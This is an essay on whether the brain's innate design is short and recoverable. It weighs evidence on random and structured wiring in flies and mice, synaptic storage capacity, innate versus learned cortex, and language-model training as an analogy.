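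Some evidence suggests that a different random set of inputs would also work. Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, investigated why the mushroom body's output neurons respond similarly in different flies although the Kenyon cells do not. They found that the similarity doesn't depend on learning. Each output neuron combines signals from so many Kenyon cells that many of their individual differences average out. In other experiments, output neurons' responses to smells differed greatly between flies, so the averaging is probably incomplete.

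Flies can also learn from patterns of activity that no natural smell would produce. Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies Can Serve*, artificially activated arbitrary sets of projection neurons and found that flies could learn to use the resulting activity as a cue. If the mushroom body can link almost any pattern to an outcome, it matters less which pattern a given smell produces.

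Once a fly has learned something, though, its memories depend on the random wiring it happened to get. Copying its learned synapses onto another fly's random inputs would scramble the memories. A copy of a particular fly's mushroom body therefore has to reproduce that fly's random wiring, while a generic mushroom body can use new random wiring.

This circuit also helps settle part of the dispute between Myers and Kurzweil. Myers said a brain with identical neurons wouldn't work, and a mushroom body whose Kenyon cells all had the same inputs would be useless. But the differences between these cells can be random, so the genome doesn't need to describe each one.

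### Structure in wiring that looked random

Much of the evidence for random inputs came from *Random convergence of olfactory inputs in the Drosophila mushroom body* (Caron et al., 2013), which examined one Kenyon cell in each of 200 flies and identified the inputs to about half of each cell's claws. Some types of projection neuron connected to more Kenyon cells than others, but there was no sign that particular types tended to share a Kenyon cell.

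Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) found a pattern in a larger sample. In *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, they traced the inputs to 7,102 claws on 1,356 Kenyon cells in a single fly and compared them with 10,000 simulations in which each claw gripped a swelling chosen at random from the whole region. One group of projection neurons supplied 1,916 claws in the real fly, compared with about 1,420 in the simulations, and its members converged on the same Kenyon cells unusually often. Nearly all the neurons in this group respond mainly to the smell of food. When the researchers cut their data down to the size of the 2013 sample, they could no longer detect the group, so the earlier sample was probably too small to show it.

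Zheng and colleagues then ran a simulation in which each claw connected at random to one of its five nearest swellings. It predicted about 1,890 claws for the food group and reproduced most of the excess convergence. The food group's axons grow close together, in the same places as the dendrites of certain types of Kenyon cell. Each claw's partner may therefore still be random, but where the cells grow limits the options to a few. The researchers found a similar food group in a second fly, which suggests that flies share the rules for where these cells grow.

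The part of the mushroom body that receives visual signals also seems to combine random wiring with a strict limit on which neurons supply input. According to *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body*, Kenyon cells there sample their inputs at random, but only 469 of the 7,851 neurons that carry visual signals into the central brain connect to them, directly or through another cell. The genome has to specify which neurons are in that pool, but not which Kenyon cells each one reaches.

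The structure in the smell circuit could affect how well it works. In a simulated test of telling smells apart, networks that sampled all types of projection neuron equally made the fewest errors. The real wiring did worse, except when all the signals came through the food group and its close associates. Zheng and colleagues suggest that flies may sample food smells more densely because they meet them often, much as the centre of the human eye samples an image more densely than the edges. An engineer who replaced the fly's wiring with a uniformly random version might get a better general-purpose smell detector, but one that serves the fly less well. How the structure affects learning in real flies is unknown.

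The cerebellum's wiring also has structure. Nguyen, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation*, mapped a small piece of a mouse's cerebellum with an electron microscope. In the preprint, *Structured connectivity in the cerebellum enables noise-resilient pattern separation*, they report that pairs of granule cells shared two or more inputs more often than in random networks with the same anatomical limits. The most connected third of the mossy fibre swellings, which supply these inputs, had four times as many partners as the least connected third. On the output side, granule cells formed synapses with only about half of the Purkinje cells their axons touched, although models often assume they do so with all of them.

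Cells that share inputs carry some of the same information, so the network can represent fewer distinct patterns. This redundancy also lets the signal survive if some cells are noisy. In simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, the real wiring separated similar patterns better than random wiring did, but separated very different patterns less well. That could suit a structure that makes fine corrections to movement.

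These results weaken the assumption that the cerebellum's wiring is random, but they don't show that its genetic design is much longer. The mouse was about 40 days old, and the researchers say learning could have produced the pattern. A short genetic rule may also be enough to produce a bias towards certain inputs. The Texas simulation that Kurzweil described used random wiring within limits and still learned to associate a tone with a puff of air, so the extra structure may improve the circuit without being essential.

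### Scrambling a whole brain

A more general way to test another draw is to scramble a real connectome on a computer and see what changes. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, did this for the brain of a fruit fly larva. The model has 2,825 neurons and 109,438 connections, and every neuron follows the same formula at each step:

new activity = 0.1 × old activity + 0.9 × tanh(input)

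The input is the activity of the neuron's partners, weighted by the number of synapses from each, plus any signal from outside. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Therianos didn't train the network or adjust individual neurons, so any difference between two versions had to come from their wiring.

Random noise entered the network through 80 input neurons. Therianos counted a neuron as active if its activity varied more than a tenth as much as was typical for the neurons that received the noise directly.

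| Wiring | What it keeps from the real brain | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Real connectome | everything | 19.9% |
| Shuffled within cell classes | each neuron's number of partners, and the number of connections between each pair of classes | 39.2% |
| Shuffled freely | each neuron's number of partners | 66.8% |
| Random network | the number of neurons and connections | 100% |

The figures for the two kinds of shuffle are averages over 1,000 versions each. Both kinds also kept the total strength of each neuron's outgoing connections unchanged. The real wiring confined the noise to fewer neurons than any of these shuffled versions did.

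The Kenyon cells showed the largest effect. Shuffling within classes activated 95 percent of them on average, while the real wiring activated 6.5 percent, or about 10 of 153 cells. A table with the correct number of connections between every pair of classes therefore does not capture whatever keeps the noise away from the Kenyon cells in this model. Therianos also removed several candidate features one at a time, such as connections that run in both directions, and found that no single one accounted for the confinement across the brain.

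Other properties barely changed. The freely shuffled networks amplified signals about as much as the real one and could carry nearly as many independent patterns of activity. Shuffling also had little effect on the expansion from projection neurons to Kenyon cells. Therianos shuffled only those connections, in 30 different ways, and measured how much the expansion increased the number of independent patterns. The increase averaged 1.42-fold for the real wiring and 1.37-fold for the shuffled versions, a difference well within the usual spread. In one run the increase was larger for the real wiring than for all 30 shuffled versions, but Therianos dropped the claim that the real wiring was special after averaging three runs. The similar averages agree with the theory that random inputs are good enough for the expansion itself.

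Therianos describes these as properties of the model, not of activity in a living larva. The model leaves out electrical pulses, differences in how neurons respond, chemicals that change the brain's state, and direct electrical connections between neurons. It also ignores whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target, although the confinement persisted in 20 tests that assigned these effects in different ways. The noise entered beyond the smell receptors, so it doesn't represent a smell. The free shuffles changed the total strength of each neuron's inputs, and restoring those totals recovered about 37 percent of the confinement. All the results come from one larva.

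For Kurzweil's argument, the main problem is that shuffled wiring differs from wiring generated afresh by the fly's own rules of development. The study used only 18 classes, so shuffling mixed up neurons that could have quite different roles. It also ignored position, which explained most of the food pattern in the adult fly. Therianos points out that distance alone poorly predicts which neurons connect in this larva, so position may explain less here. But the fly's genome has room for rules much more detailed than an 18-by-18 table.

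The result therefore shows that cell classes are too crude a description, but it doesn't show that every synapse has to be in its exact place. Modeling a second larva would be a better test, because its random wiring would be different. If its Kenyon cells also stayed quiet in the model, the cause would probably be rules that both larvae share.

### Differences between identical animals

Comparing animals with the same genome shows how much wiring can vary by chance. *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (Witvliet, Mulcahy and Mitchell, 2021) maps the brains of eight genetically identical roundworms, from newly hatched to adult, including two adults to allow a comparison at the same age. The overall shape of the brain was the same throughout, but roughly 40 percent of the connections between pairs of neurons varied from worm to worm. These were mostly weak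 and accounted for only about 16 percent of the synapses.

The worm's genome has ample room for a complete list of its connections, yet its wiring still varies, so limited genome space is not the only reason for random wiring. Growth is noisy, and removing the noise would take extra mechanisms that may not be worth having if the animal functions without them. De Domenico argues that control and error correction can keep the result good enough despite the noise.

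Some of this variation affects behaviour. *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system* (Linneweber et al., 2020) examined how flies walk towards a visible object. Some flies head for it quite directly, while others wander. The researchers linked this to a group of visual neurons whose wiring differs between the left and right sides of the brain, more in some flies than in others. Flies with more lopsided wiring kept better to their target. The differences in wiring were not inherited. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the link between wiring and behaviour disappeared, and when they made the wiring more lopsided, the flies' aim improved.

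So random differences in wiring can change a fly's habits and still leave it a working fly. An engineer building a generic fly brain could accept those differences, but one copying a particular fly would have to measure the wiring on both sides of its brain. The same distinction applies to emulating a generic human brain or copying a particular person's.

### Many settings for one rhythm

Degeneracy is easiest to see in a much smaller circuit. About 30 neurons control the movements of a lobster's stomach, and some of them produce a steady rhythm in which groups of cells fire in a fixed order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder built a three-cell model of this rhythm and simulated more than 20 million versions of it, varying the synapse strengths and the properties of each cell.

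About 4 million versions produced the right kind of rhythm, and roughly 450,000 of those also matched the timing measured in real animals. Some of the matching versions had very different settings from one another. A synapse could be strong in one and weak in another because other settings compensated for the difference.

This partly supports Kurzweil, because an engineer doesn't need to find the exact settings of one lobster. But only about 2 percent of the versions matched real animals, so random settings would usually fail. Either the genome has to specify a working combination, or the animal has to find one by adjusting its cells until the rhythm is right. An engineer who treated the settings as noise would miss the mechanism that makes them work together.

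Averaging can fail too. In 2002, Jorge Golowasch and colleagues averaged the settings of many versions of a model neuron that all fired in the same way. A model neuron with those average settings fired differently. If two settings have to balance each other, the average of two working combinations may not work.

### Whether individual variation hides the principles

In *Lost in translation*, Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak (2019) start from the same fact as Kurzweil but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think brain research has led to so few treatments partly because scientists assume everyone's brain works the same way.

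Nachev and colleagues argue that brains can share an architecture only as far as genes, environment and their interaction specify it identically. Environments vary, so most of what people share has to come from the genome. But specifying the brain's synapses would take at least 10¹⁴ bits, far more than the genome can hold, a gap they call "an information chasm". They conclude that much of the brain's working architecture can't be the same in everyone. In their view, development starts from randomness and feedback then shapes each brain separately, so different people end up with different solutions to the same problem.

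Nachev and colleagues illustrate the consequences with watches. Averaging 45 pictures of one watch mechanism, each with its own random noise, cancels the noise and makes the mechanism clear. If the pictures show 45 different mechanisms, the average is a smudge. Most brain studies average over groups of people, which makes sense only if brains are like the first set of pictures. Nachev and colleagues cite the lobster's stomach as a simple system that resembles the second set. They recommend models with very many variables, fitted to data from many people and judged by how well they predict individuals, even if nobody can understand how the models work.

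Genome size alone is a poor guide to how much individuals' wiring differs. A small genome doesn't imply different architectures, because a short rule can produce a very long list of connections that is the same in everyone, even if the list takes 10¹⁴ bits to write out. In the fly's visual system, one circuit recurs in neighbouring columns with less than 1 percent of contacts out of place. The worm's genome has plenty of room to specify its wiring, but the wiring still varies between individuals.

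A better version of the argument uses compression. If the wiring list Zador estimated for the human brain were compressed by 99 percent, it would still be about 6,000 times larger than the genome, and most of the excess would have to come from chance and experience, which differ between people. Nobody has a human connectome to compress, but Bénichou and colleagues found that lossless compression shrank the worm and fly networks they tested by only 11 to 38 percent. Nachev and colleagues are therefore probably right that people's brains differ enormously at the level of single synapses.

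It's less clear that these differences obscure the principles. Nachev and colleagues argue that any part that contributes to a function must be causally relevant to it. They compare the brain to artificial neural networks, where switching off units usually worsens performance gradually and no single unit is critical. This is a good reason to include many variables when predicting how an injury will affect a particular patient. But every Kenyon cell's inputs are causally relevant too, since they determine which smells make it fire, and biologists can still explain how the expansion works without listing them.

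Likewise, an average picture of the 45 watch mechanisms would be useless, but a watchmaker who took a few apart would find that each has a source of energy, a part that swings at a steady rate and gears that turn the hands. All versions of the lobster model share a plan of which cells can influence which, and they differ only in the strengths of those influences and the cells' own properties. Comparing solutions can even help identify the principle, because whatever they all share is more likely to be essential. Nachev and colleagues also expect "family resemblances" between brains, though they look for them with statistics instead of by working out mechanisms.

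We don't know how far this reply applies to human thought. The fly's mushroom body and the lobster's stomach have clear functions that researchers can measure. In the cortex, people might differ only in details, or they might use different methods for tasks such as reading or mental arithmetic. If the methods differ, an engineer could find several sets of principles where Kurzweil expects one. Any of them might be enough to build a machine, since it needs only one method that works.

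Emulating a generic human brain would be harder. A laboratory is unlikely to get every measurement it needs from a single brain, so a project might combine the wiring of one person with the synapse strengths of another and the average cell properties of a third. The result could fail even if every measurement were correct, because each person's synapses and cells may have adjusted to one another. The builders would need either complete data from one person or an understanding of how a brain adjusts its synapses and cells to work together.

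## What learning adds

A fruit fly starts life with partly random connections to its Kenyon cells, so its genome can't specify which of those cells will respond to a dangerous smell, and the fly has to learn this. When a smell comes with an electric shock, the Kenyon cells that respond to the smell are active just as other neurons release dopamine, a chemical signal. This weakens the synapses from those Kenyon cells to output neurons that normally prompt the fly to approach, so the fly turns away the next time it meets the smell.

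### How synapses store experience

In mammals, the best-studied form of learning strengthens synapses. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex and hippocampus sit on spines, small knobs on a dendrite. If the sending and receiving neurons fire at nearly the same time, calcium flows into the spine and the cell adds receptors there, so the same signal has a larger effect in future. The cell has to make new proteins for the change to last more than a few hours, and the spine often grows. Other patterns of activity weaken synapses, and neurons form new synapses and lose old ones.

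Some biologists doubt that synapses can store a memory for life. In *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, Cook (2026) points out that most spines in the hippocampus last only about two weeks. Fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook speculates that gene activity in the cell nucleus stores long-term memories instead. Most neuroscientists still favour synapses, and the following storage estimates assume they are right.

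### How much a synapse can hold

The amount of information in a synapse's strength depends on how many different strengths the synapse can reliably have. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimated this number from the occasional cases in which one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same signals, and the receiving neuron has responded in the same way, so their strengths should match if experience sets them precisely.

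The researchers reconstructed a tiny block of rat hippocampus from electron microscope images and used the volume of each spine's head as a measure of its synapse's strength. The largest head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. In the matching pairs, where one axon contacted the same dendrite twice, the volumes typically varied by only about 8 percent. When an axon contacted two different dendrites, the spines were no more alike than random ones, which suggests that shared history explains the match. The full range has room for about 26 sizes if an ideal observer must tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 percent of the time. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

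That estimate came from just 17 pairs, and the 69 percent threshold is a convention. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same block with a different method and found 24 sizes, give or take about five. It estimated 4.1 to 4.6 bits of information per synapse, allowing for some sizes being more common than others.

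Synapses in other parts of the brain may store less. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports only five distinguishable synapse sizes, or about 2 bits, in the dentate gyrus, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that paired synapses in the mouse's visual cortex tend to fall in the same size class, small or large, but not to match in exact size within it. If only the class reflects experience, each of those synapses stores at most 1 bit.

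A hundred trillion synapses could store 12.5 terabytes at 1 bit each, or 59 terabytes at 4.7 bits each. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* argues that synapses can also store information through where they grow. Choosing a target among 10,000 neighbouring neurons could add as many as 13 bits per synapse, more than the synapse's strength holds. These limits assume that every synapse can be inspected directly. A brain has to retrieve its memories through the activity of neurons, so it can probably use much less.

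### How much a person takes in

A brain with room for 59 terabytes may hold less knowledge than that. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how quickly people take in and use information. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about 1 bit, and the typist handles roughly 10 bits per second.

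Tasks that don't involve typing gave similar rates. One competitor looked at a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A record holder who memorised a shuffled deck of cards reached 18 bits per second. The highest figures in the survey were 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects.

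A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so someone who took in 10 bits every second and never slept or forgot anything would acquire 32 billion bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Over 80 years with 16 waking hours a day, the total would be about 2 gigabytes. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer put a lifetime's memory much lower, at roughly a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. He based this estimate on experiments on how much people remember from text, pictures and other material, and allowed for forgetting.

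The rate of 10 bits per second covers only information that affects a task's outcome. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

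The lifetime total depends more on whether people learn things they can't report. The colour-sensing cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. If the brain permanently kept one bit in a million from a stream of a billion bits per second, it would gain 1,000 bits per second, or about 400 gigabytes in a century.

Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning adds very little information. In one experiment, kittens grew up seeing only vertical stripes, which changed their visual cortex. Even with head movements, the kittens saw only lines within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180. Learning this narrower range takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The same adjustment applies everywhere in the visual field, so the brain doesn't have to learn it separately at each point.

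That explains the kittens well, but it covers only one simple regularity. A person who can recognise a regional accent or a friend's walk has learned many specific patterns they cannot describe. Nobody has measured how much information these patterns contain. Four gigabytes is a reasonable estimate of what people could consciously memorise, but it is not a proven limit on what the brain stores from experience.

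| Basis of estimate | Lifetime total | Compared with the genome's 750 MB | Compared with 60 MB of functional DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's memory experiments | 125 MB | one sixth | 2 times |
| 10 bits per second for a century | 3.9 GB | 5 times | 66 times |
| 50 bits per second for a century | 20 GB | 26 times | 330 times |
| One bit in a million from a billion bits per second | about 400 GB | 530 times | 6,600 times |
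| Storage at 1 bit per synapse | 12.5 TB | 17,000 times | 210,000 times |
| Storage at 4.7 bits per synapse | 59 TB | 78,000 times | 980,000 times |

These figures affect step 4 of Kurzweil's argument, in which chance and learning supply the detail that the genome leaves out. Zador's list of every connection in the human brain would fill about 460 terabytes. If people take in only a few gigabytes, learning accounts for very little of that list, and most of it must come from chance. This would help an engineer, because random detail is much easier to supply than learned content.

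### What a brain can do before it learns

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, which he revised in 2026, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He thinks the signals from these regions are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and improve only through learning. He includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, work from birth. They contain innate drives and reflexes, and their signals help direct what the rest of the brain learns.

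In Byrnes's view, the brain does not start as a blank slate, because genes specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. Innate circuits can also guide learning towards a particular result. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird learns to sing by trying different sounds until it produces the right song, but its brainstem largely determines in advance what it will learn.

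Zador argues instead that most animal behaviour is innate and that learning mainly fills in details. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a squirrel can jump between trees within months. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and young mice raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador thinks evolution has done much of the learning and passed on the results as wiring rules. Learning in the animal's lifetime then builds on these innate circuits. For example, a baby can distinguish faces soon after birth but has to learn whose faces they are.

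Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single unit and doesn't consider that the cortex might work very differently from the brainstem. Much of Zador's evidence is compatible with both views. The deer mice show that burrow shape is inherited, but not which part of the brain determines it. An innate drive in the brainstem could lead each mouse to practise until its burrow felt right.

Byrnes predicts that useful abilities an animal has before it could have learned them come from the brainstem, the hypothalamus and a few similar regions, whereas on Zador's view some of them could come from the cortex. Byrnes cites a 2023 review in which Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph concluded that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gradually starts to do so over the first year and beyond.

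This is hard to test in newborns. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, since flashing lights and music can also make newborns stick out their tongues. Babies may also have learned something in the womb, and a three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds.

The evidence on faces is also mixed. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer faces when they first see them, as Zador notes. Michael Arcaro and colleagues found in 2017 that such monkeys didn't develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, so their preference may come from elsewhere in the brain. But in people born blind, touching a model of a face activates roughly the same area of cortex that responds to faces in sighted people. Genes may therefore determine where in the brain face recognition can develop, while the ability itself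 requires experience.

Byrnes also argues that if chance determines which inputs a granule cell receives, the genome can't specify what the cell's signals mean, so the neurons that receive them have to learn it. This is persuasive for knowledge about particular smells or movements, but it isn't a general rule, because Mittal and colleagues found that some of the mushroom body's output neurons respond alike in different flies without any learning.

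Byrnes and Zador agree that animals inherit both useful behaviours and ways of learning, and both think that much of the cortex shares a basic plan. They disagree about how much useful knowledge the cortex contains before it has learned anything. If Byrnes is right, an engineer could start with an untrained artificial cortex, although it would still need innate drives. If Zador is right, the engineer would also have to recover the cortex's innate scaffold, or use much more training to make up for its absence.

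### Whether any part of the cortex can do any job

If the whole cortex ran the same learning algorithm, as Kurzweil claims, an area's inputs would largely determine what it learned to do. In the best-known test, researchers led by Mriganka Sur redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the thalamus that normally supplies the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex responded to light and contained a map of neurons that preferred lines at different angles, much like the map in a normal visual cortex. The connections within the area had also come to resemble those of visual cortex, although the researchers had not directly altered them.

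In a later experiment, the team changed the wiring on only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to report whether they had seen a light or heard a sound. The ferrets could still detect the light after the researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway on the rewired side. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals could hardly detect the light on that side, so the auditory cortex had been helping them to see.

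*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) accepts these results but argues that scientists have read too much into them. Detecting a light is a simple task and doesn't show that the ferrets used the map of line angles. Auditory and visual cortex also have similar basic circuits, so both may perform the same general operation on whatever signals they receive. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the researchers had sent the visual signals to the prefrontal cortex, which has different circuits.

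People blind from birth provide another test, without surgery. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read braille, listen to complex sounds or process language. In one study, magnetic stimulation over this area doubled their errors in reading braille. But Makin and Krakauer point out that stimulation was more disruptive there than over the area that receives touch signals from the reading hand, which is odd if the visual cortex merely took over some of the processing of touch. Stimulation can also spread to other areas, and later work suggested that it had interfered with language rather than touch.

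Makin and Krakauer argue that the brain strengthens abilities an area already has rather than giving it new ones. Many visual areas receive some signals from touch and hearing even in sighted people, and these signals may become stronger in blind people. Strengthening existing abilities could also explain why some children who lose language areas on the left side of the brain in early strokes use the matching areas on the right, which already respond to language in healthy people. Most babies who have such strokes have lasting disabilities, which would be surprising if healthy cortex could easily take on any job.

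Other researchers argue that the cortex is more flexible. In *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* (2024), Elizabeth Saccone, Mengyu Tian and Marina Bedny argued that some changes in blind people go beyond strengthening a similar ability. For example, parts of their visual cortex respond to the grammar of sentences, which has little to do with seeing. The researchers propose that connections present at birth limit the jobs an area can do, and experience determines which of those jobs it takes on. Another 2024 study, of 475 sighted newborns, found that activity in some visual areas was linked to the rest of the brain in a pattern more like that of blind adults than sighted ones. Those areas may therefore need vision to develop their usual role.

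Even Makin and Krakauer's account supports part of Kurzweil's claim. If the auditory cortex can process visual signals because it performs the same basic operation as the visual cortex, an engineer might be able to use one design for both. But the experiments don't show that this design would work for planning or language, or that cortical areas could exchange functions without the right connections.

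### A short program with a large education

Language models show how much a short design can learn. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released nanochat, a complete set of programs for training a small chatbot and talking to it. The published sizes for its standard model let readers compare the design with what it learns.

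| Part | Amount | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | 8,304 lines | 330,000 bytes |
| Trained weights | 561 million | 1.1 billion bytes |
| Text for the main training | 11.2 billion tokens | 54 billion bytes |

The weights start as random numbers or zeros, and after training they fill a file more than 3,000 times as large as the code. The model has learned less than the file's size suggests, just as a person knows less than their number of synapses suggests. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models of this kind can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, nanochat could hold about 250 million bytes of learned content, roughly 750 times the length of its code.

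Making the network larger requires hardly any more code. Karpathy also trained a version with 32 layers instead of 20, which has 1.9 billion weights and learned from 38 billion tokens. The extra knowledge came from the text, while the design stayed almost the same. (The line count leaves out general software that nanochat depends on, such as the PyTorch library. Like the machinery of an egg cell, this software takes a lot of space to describe, but it contains no knowledge of French or history.)

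So step 4 of Kurzweil's argument is possible in principle, because a short design and random starting values can lead to a network full of detailed knowledge. But the brain may work differently. People wrote nanochat's code after decades of research on learning from large collections of text, while evolution could have produced a brain with more innate knowledge, or with many specialised learning rules instead of one general rule.

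Nanochat also needs far more language than a child does. Its training text contains roughly 9 billion words, while a child hears fewer than 100 million by the age of 13, according to the organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on limited text. At 1 bit per character and 10 bits per second, a person would need about 170 years to take in nanochat's training text. Even so, Karpathy compares talking to the trained model with talking to a kindergartener. Zador would explain the difference by saying that training an artificial network has to replace evolution as well as childhood learning. Children may also have a better learning rule, and they learn from sight, touch and conversation as well as words.

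A program can sometimes learn without outside data. A computer can become very good at Go by playing against itself, because the rules determine who wins. But no learning rule can produce the French word for "bread" or the street plan of Paris without information from the world.

An engineer who recovered the brain's innate design would still have to educate the machine. At 10 bits per second, a 20-year-old has taken in only about 500 megabytes during waking hours, but nobody knows how to write out that information and install it in a brain. The machine would have to extract what mattered from a much larger stream of sights, sounds and conversation. It would also need a real or simulated body to learn to move, and some equivalent of innate drives to direct its attention.

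The timing of experience might matter too. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one of a kitten's eyes closed for its first few months, the kitten saw very poorly with that eye after they opened it. Closing an adult cat's eye had much less effect. A machine that closely copied the brain's development could also need particular experiences at particular times.

Engineers might have to complete this education only once, because they could then copy the learned synapse strengths to other machines, as they do with a language model's weights. As with a fly's memories, the learned strengths would work only in machines with the same random wiring as the original.

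## Whether a short design is easy to find

Even if the brain's innate design fits in 25 million bytes, as Kurzweil claimed, his conclusion that people can reverse-engineer it also depends on short designs being reasonably easy to find, and many are not. An engineer could look for the brain's design by working backwards from finished brains or forwards from the genome.

### Working backwards from the brain

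Twenty-five million bytes is 200 million bits, so there are 2^200,000,000 possible designs of that length, a number with about 60 million digits. Converting the bytes into a million lines of code doesn't make a suitable design easier to find, because a programmer who knows that such a program exists still doesn't know which lines to write.

Kurzweil used the Mandelbrot set to show that a tiny formula can produce endless detail, but recovering the formula from the picture is a different task. Someone who had only the picture would first have to guess that each point stands for a number in a repeated calculation, and that black marks the points where the result never runs off to infinity. Then they could start trying formulas. With 50 possible symbols, there are about 16 billion formulas six symbols long, and a computer could test them all. There are about 10¹⁰² formulas of 60 symbols, far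 more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. (Nobody had to solve this puzzle for the Mandelbrot set, because mathematicians had studied such formulas for decades before anyone drew the picture.)

A computer isn't guaranteed to find the brain's design by compressing data about brains as far as possible, because no method can find, for every file, the shortest program that prints it. Suppose such a method existed and took up 10,000 bytes. A programmer could add a few lines to make it go through all possible files in order and print the first one whose shortest program was longer than a million bytes. The resulting program would be little more than 10,000 bytes long, but it would print a file that no program under a million bytes can print. That is a contradiction, so the method can't exist.

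The proof doesn't rule out methods that work on some objects, and an engineer needs only a reasonably short program for one object. But some short programs are practically impossible to recover from their output. Encryption software can stretch a 32-byte key into gigabytes of output that looks random, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the key from that output, even with a full description of the software. Encryption is an extreme case, though, because brains didn't evolve to be hard to decipher.

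However, a huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a search hopeless. *counting arguments and ai*, a blog post by segyges, criticises arguments that count a system's possible states and conclude that nobody could find one of the few that work. Creationists have reasoned this way when they compare a protein's chance of assembling itself to that of a tornado assembling a Boeing 747. But evolution keeps small improvements and builds on them, rather than drawing proteins at random. Training a neural network also works by small improvements. The chatbot nanochat has 561 million weights. Even at one bit per weight, these have far more possible settings than there are designs of 25 million bytes, yet training finds a useful setting within hours.

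The difficulty therefore depends on whether a partly correct design works at least partly. A slightly better set of weights makes slightly better predictions, so a training program can improve the weights in small steps. A half-correct guess at the brain's design might produce no improvement that an engineer could recognise. Shuvaev and colleagues note that the simple growth rules in earlier models didn't typically produce networks capable of complex computation. Evolution had feedback at every stage, because each ancestor's brain worked well enough for the animal to reproduce, but it also had far more time and many more trials than any laboratory has. Zador puts the search at hundreds of millions of years and "countless quadrillions of individuals".

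### Working forwards from the genome

Biologists already have the genome, whereas someone with only a picture of the Mandelbrot set lacks the code that generates it. But Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, argues that having the genome isn't enough to know what it will produce. In a passage from his book *The Self-Assembling Brain*, quoted in TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), he explains that active genes make products that change which genes become active next, and that a particular step may be possible only once in an animal's development. The genome therefore doesn't describe the finished brain, and the only way to get from one to the other is to run every step.

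Hiesinger illustrates this with Rule 110, a very simple program that acts on a row of ones and zeros. At each step, every cell in the row gets a new value that depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

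The whole rule is the eight digits in the bottom row, which are the number 110 written in binary. Yet with the right starting row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. No general shortcut can therefore predict what a row will eventually do, because it would also predict whether any given computer program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

Some short rules have shortcuts, even though there is no general one. Under Rule 90, a close relative, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Starting from a single 1, this rule produces a pattern of nested triangles, and a formula gives the value of any cell in the millionth row without computing the earlier rows. Brain development may have some regularities of this kind. Qiao's model predicted most of the connections between cell types in part of the mouse retina without simulating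 growth, although it started from gene activity in cells that had already developed.

Hiesinger's argument counts against trying to compute a brain from DNA without simulating development, but Kurzweil proposed scanning finished brains instead. Biologists also don't need a simulation to see what development produces, because they can inspect real embryos at any stage.

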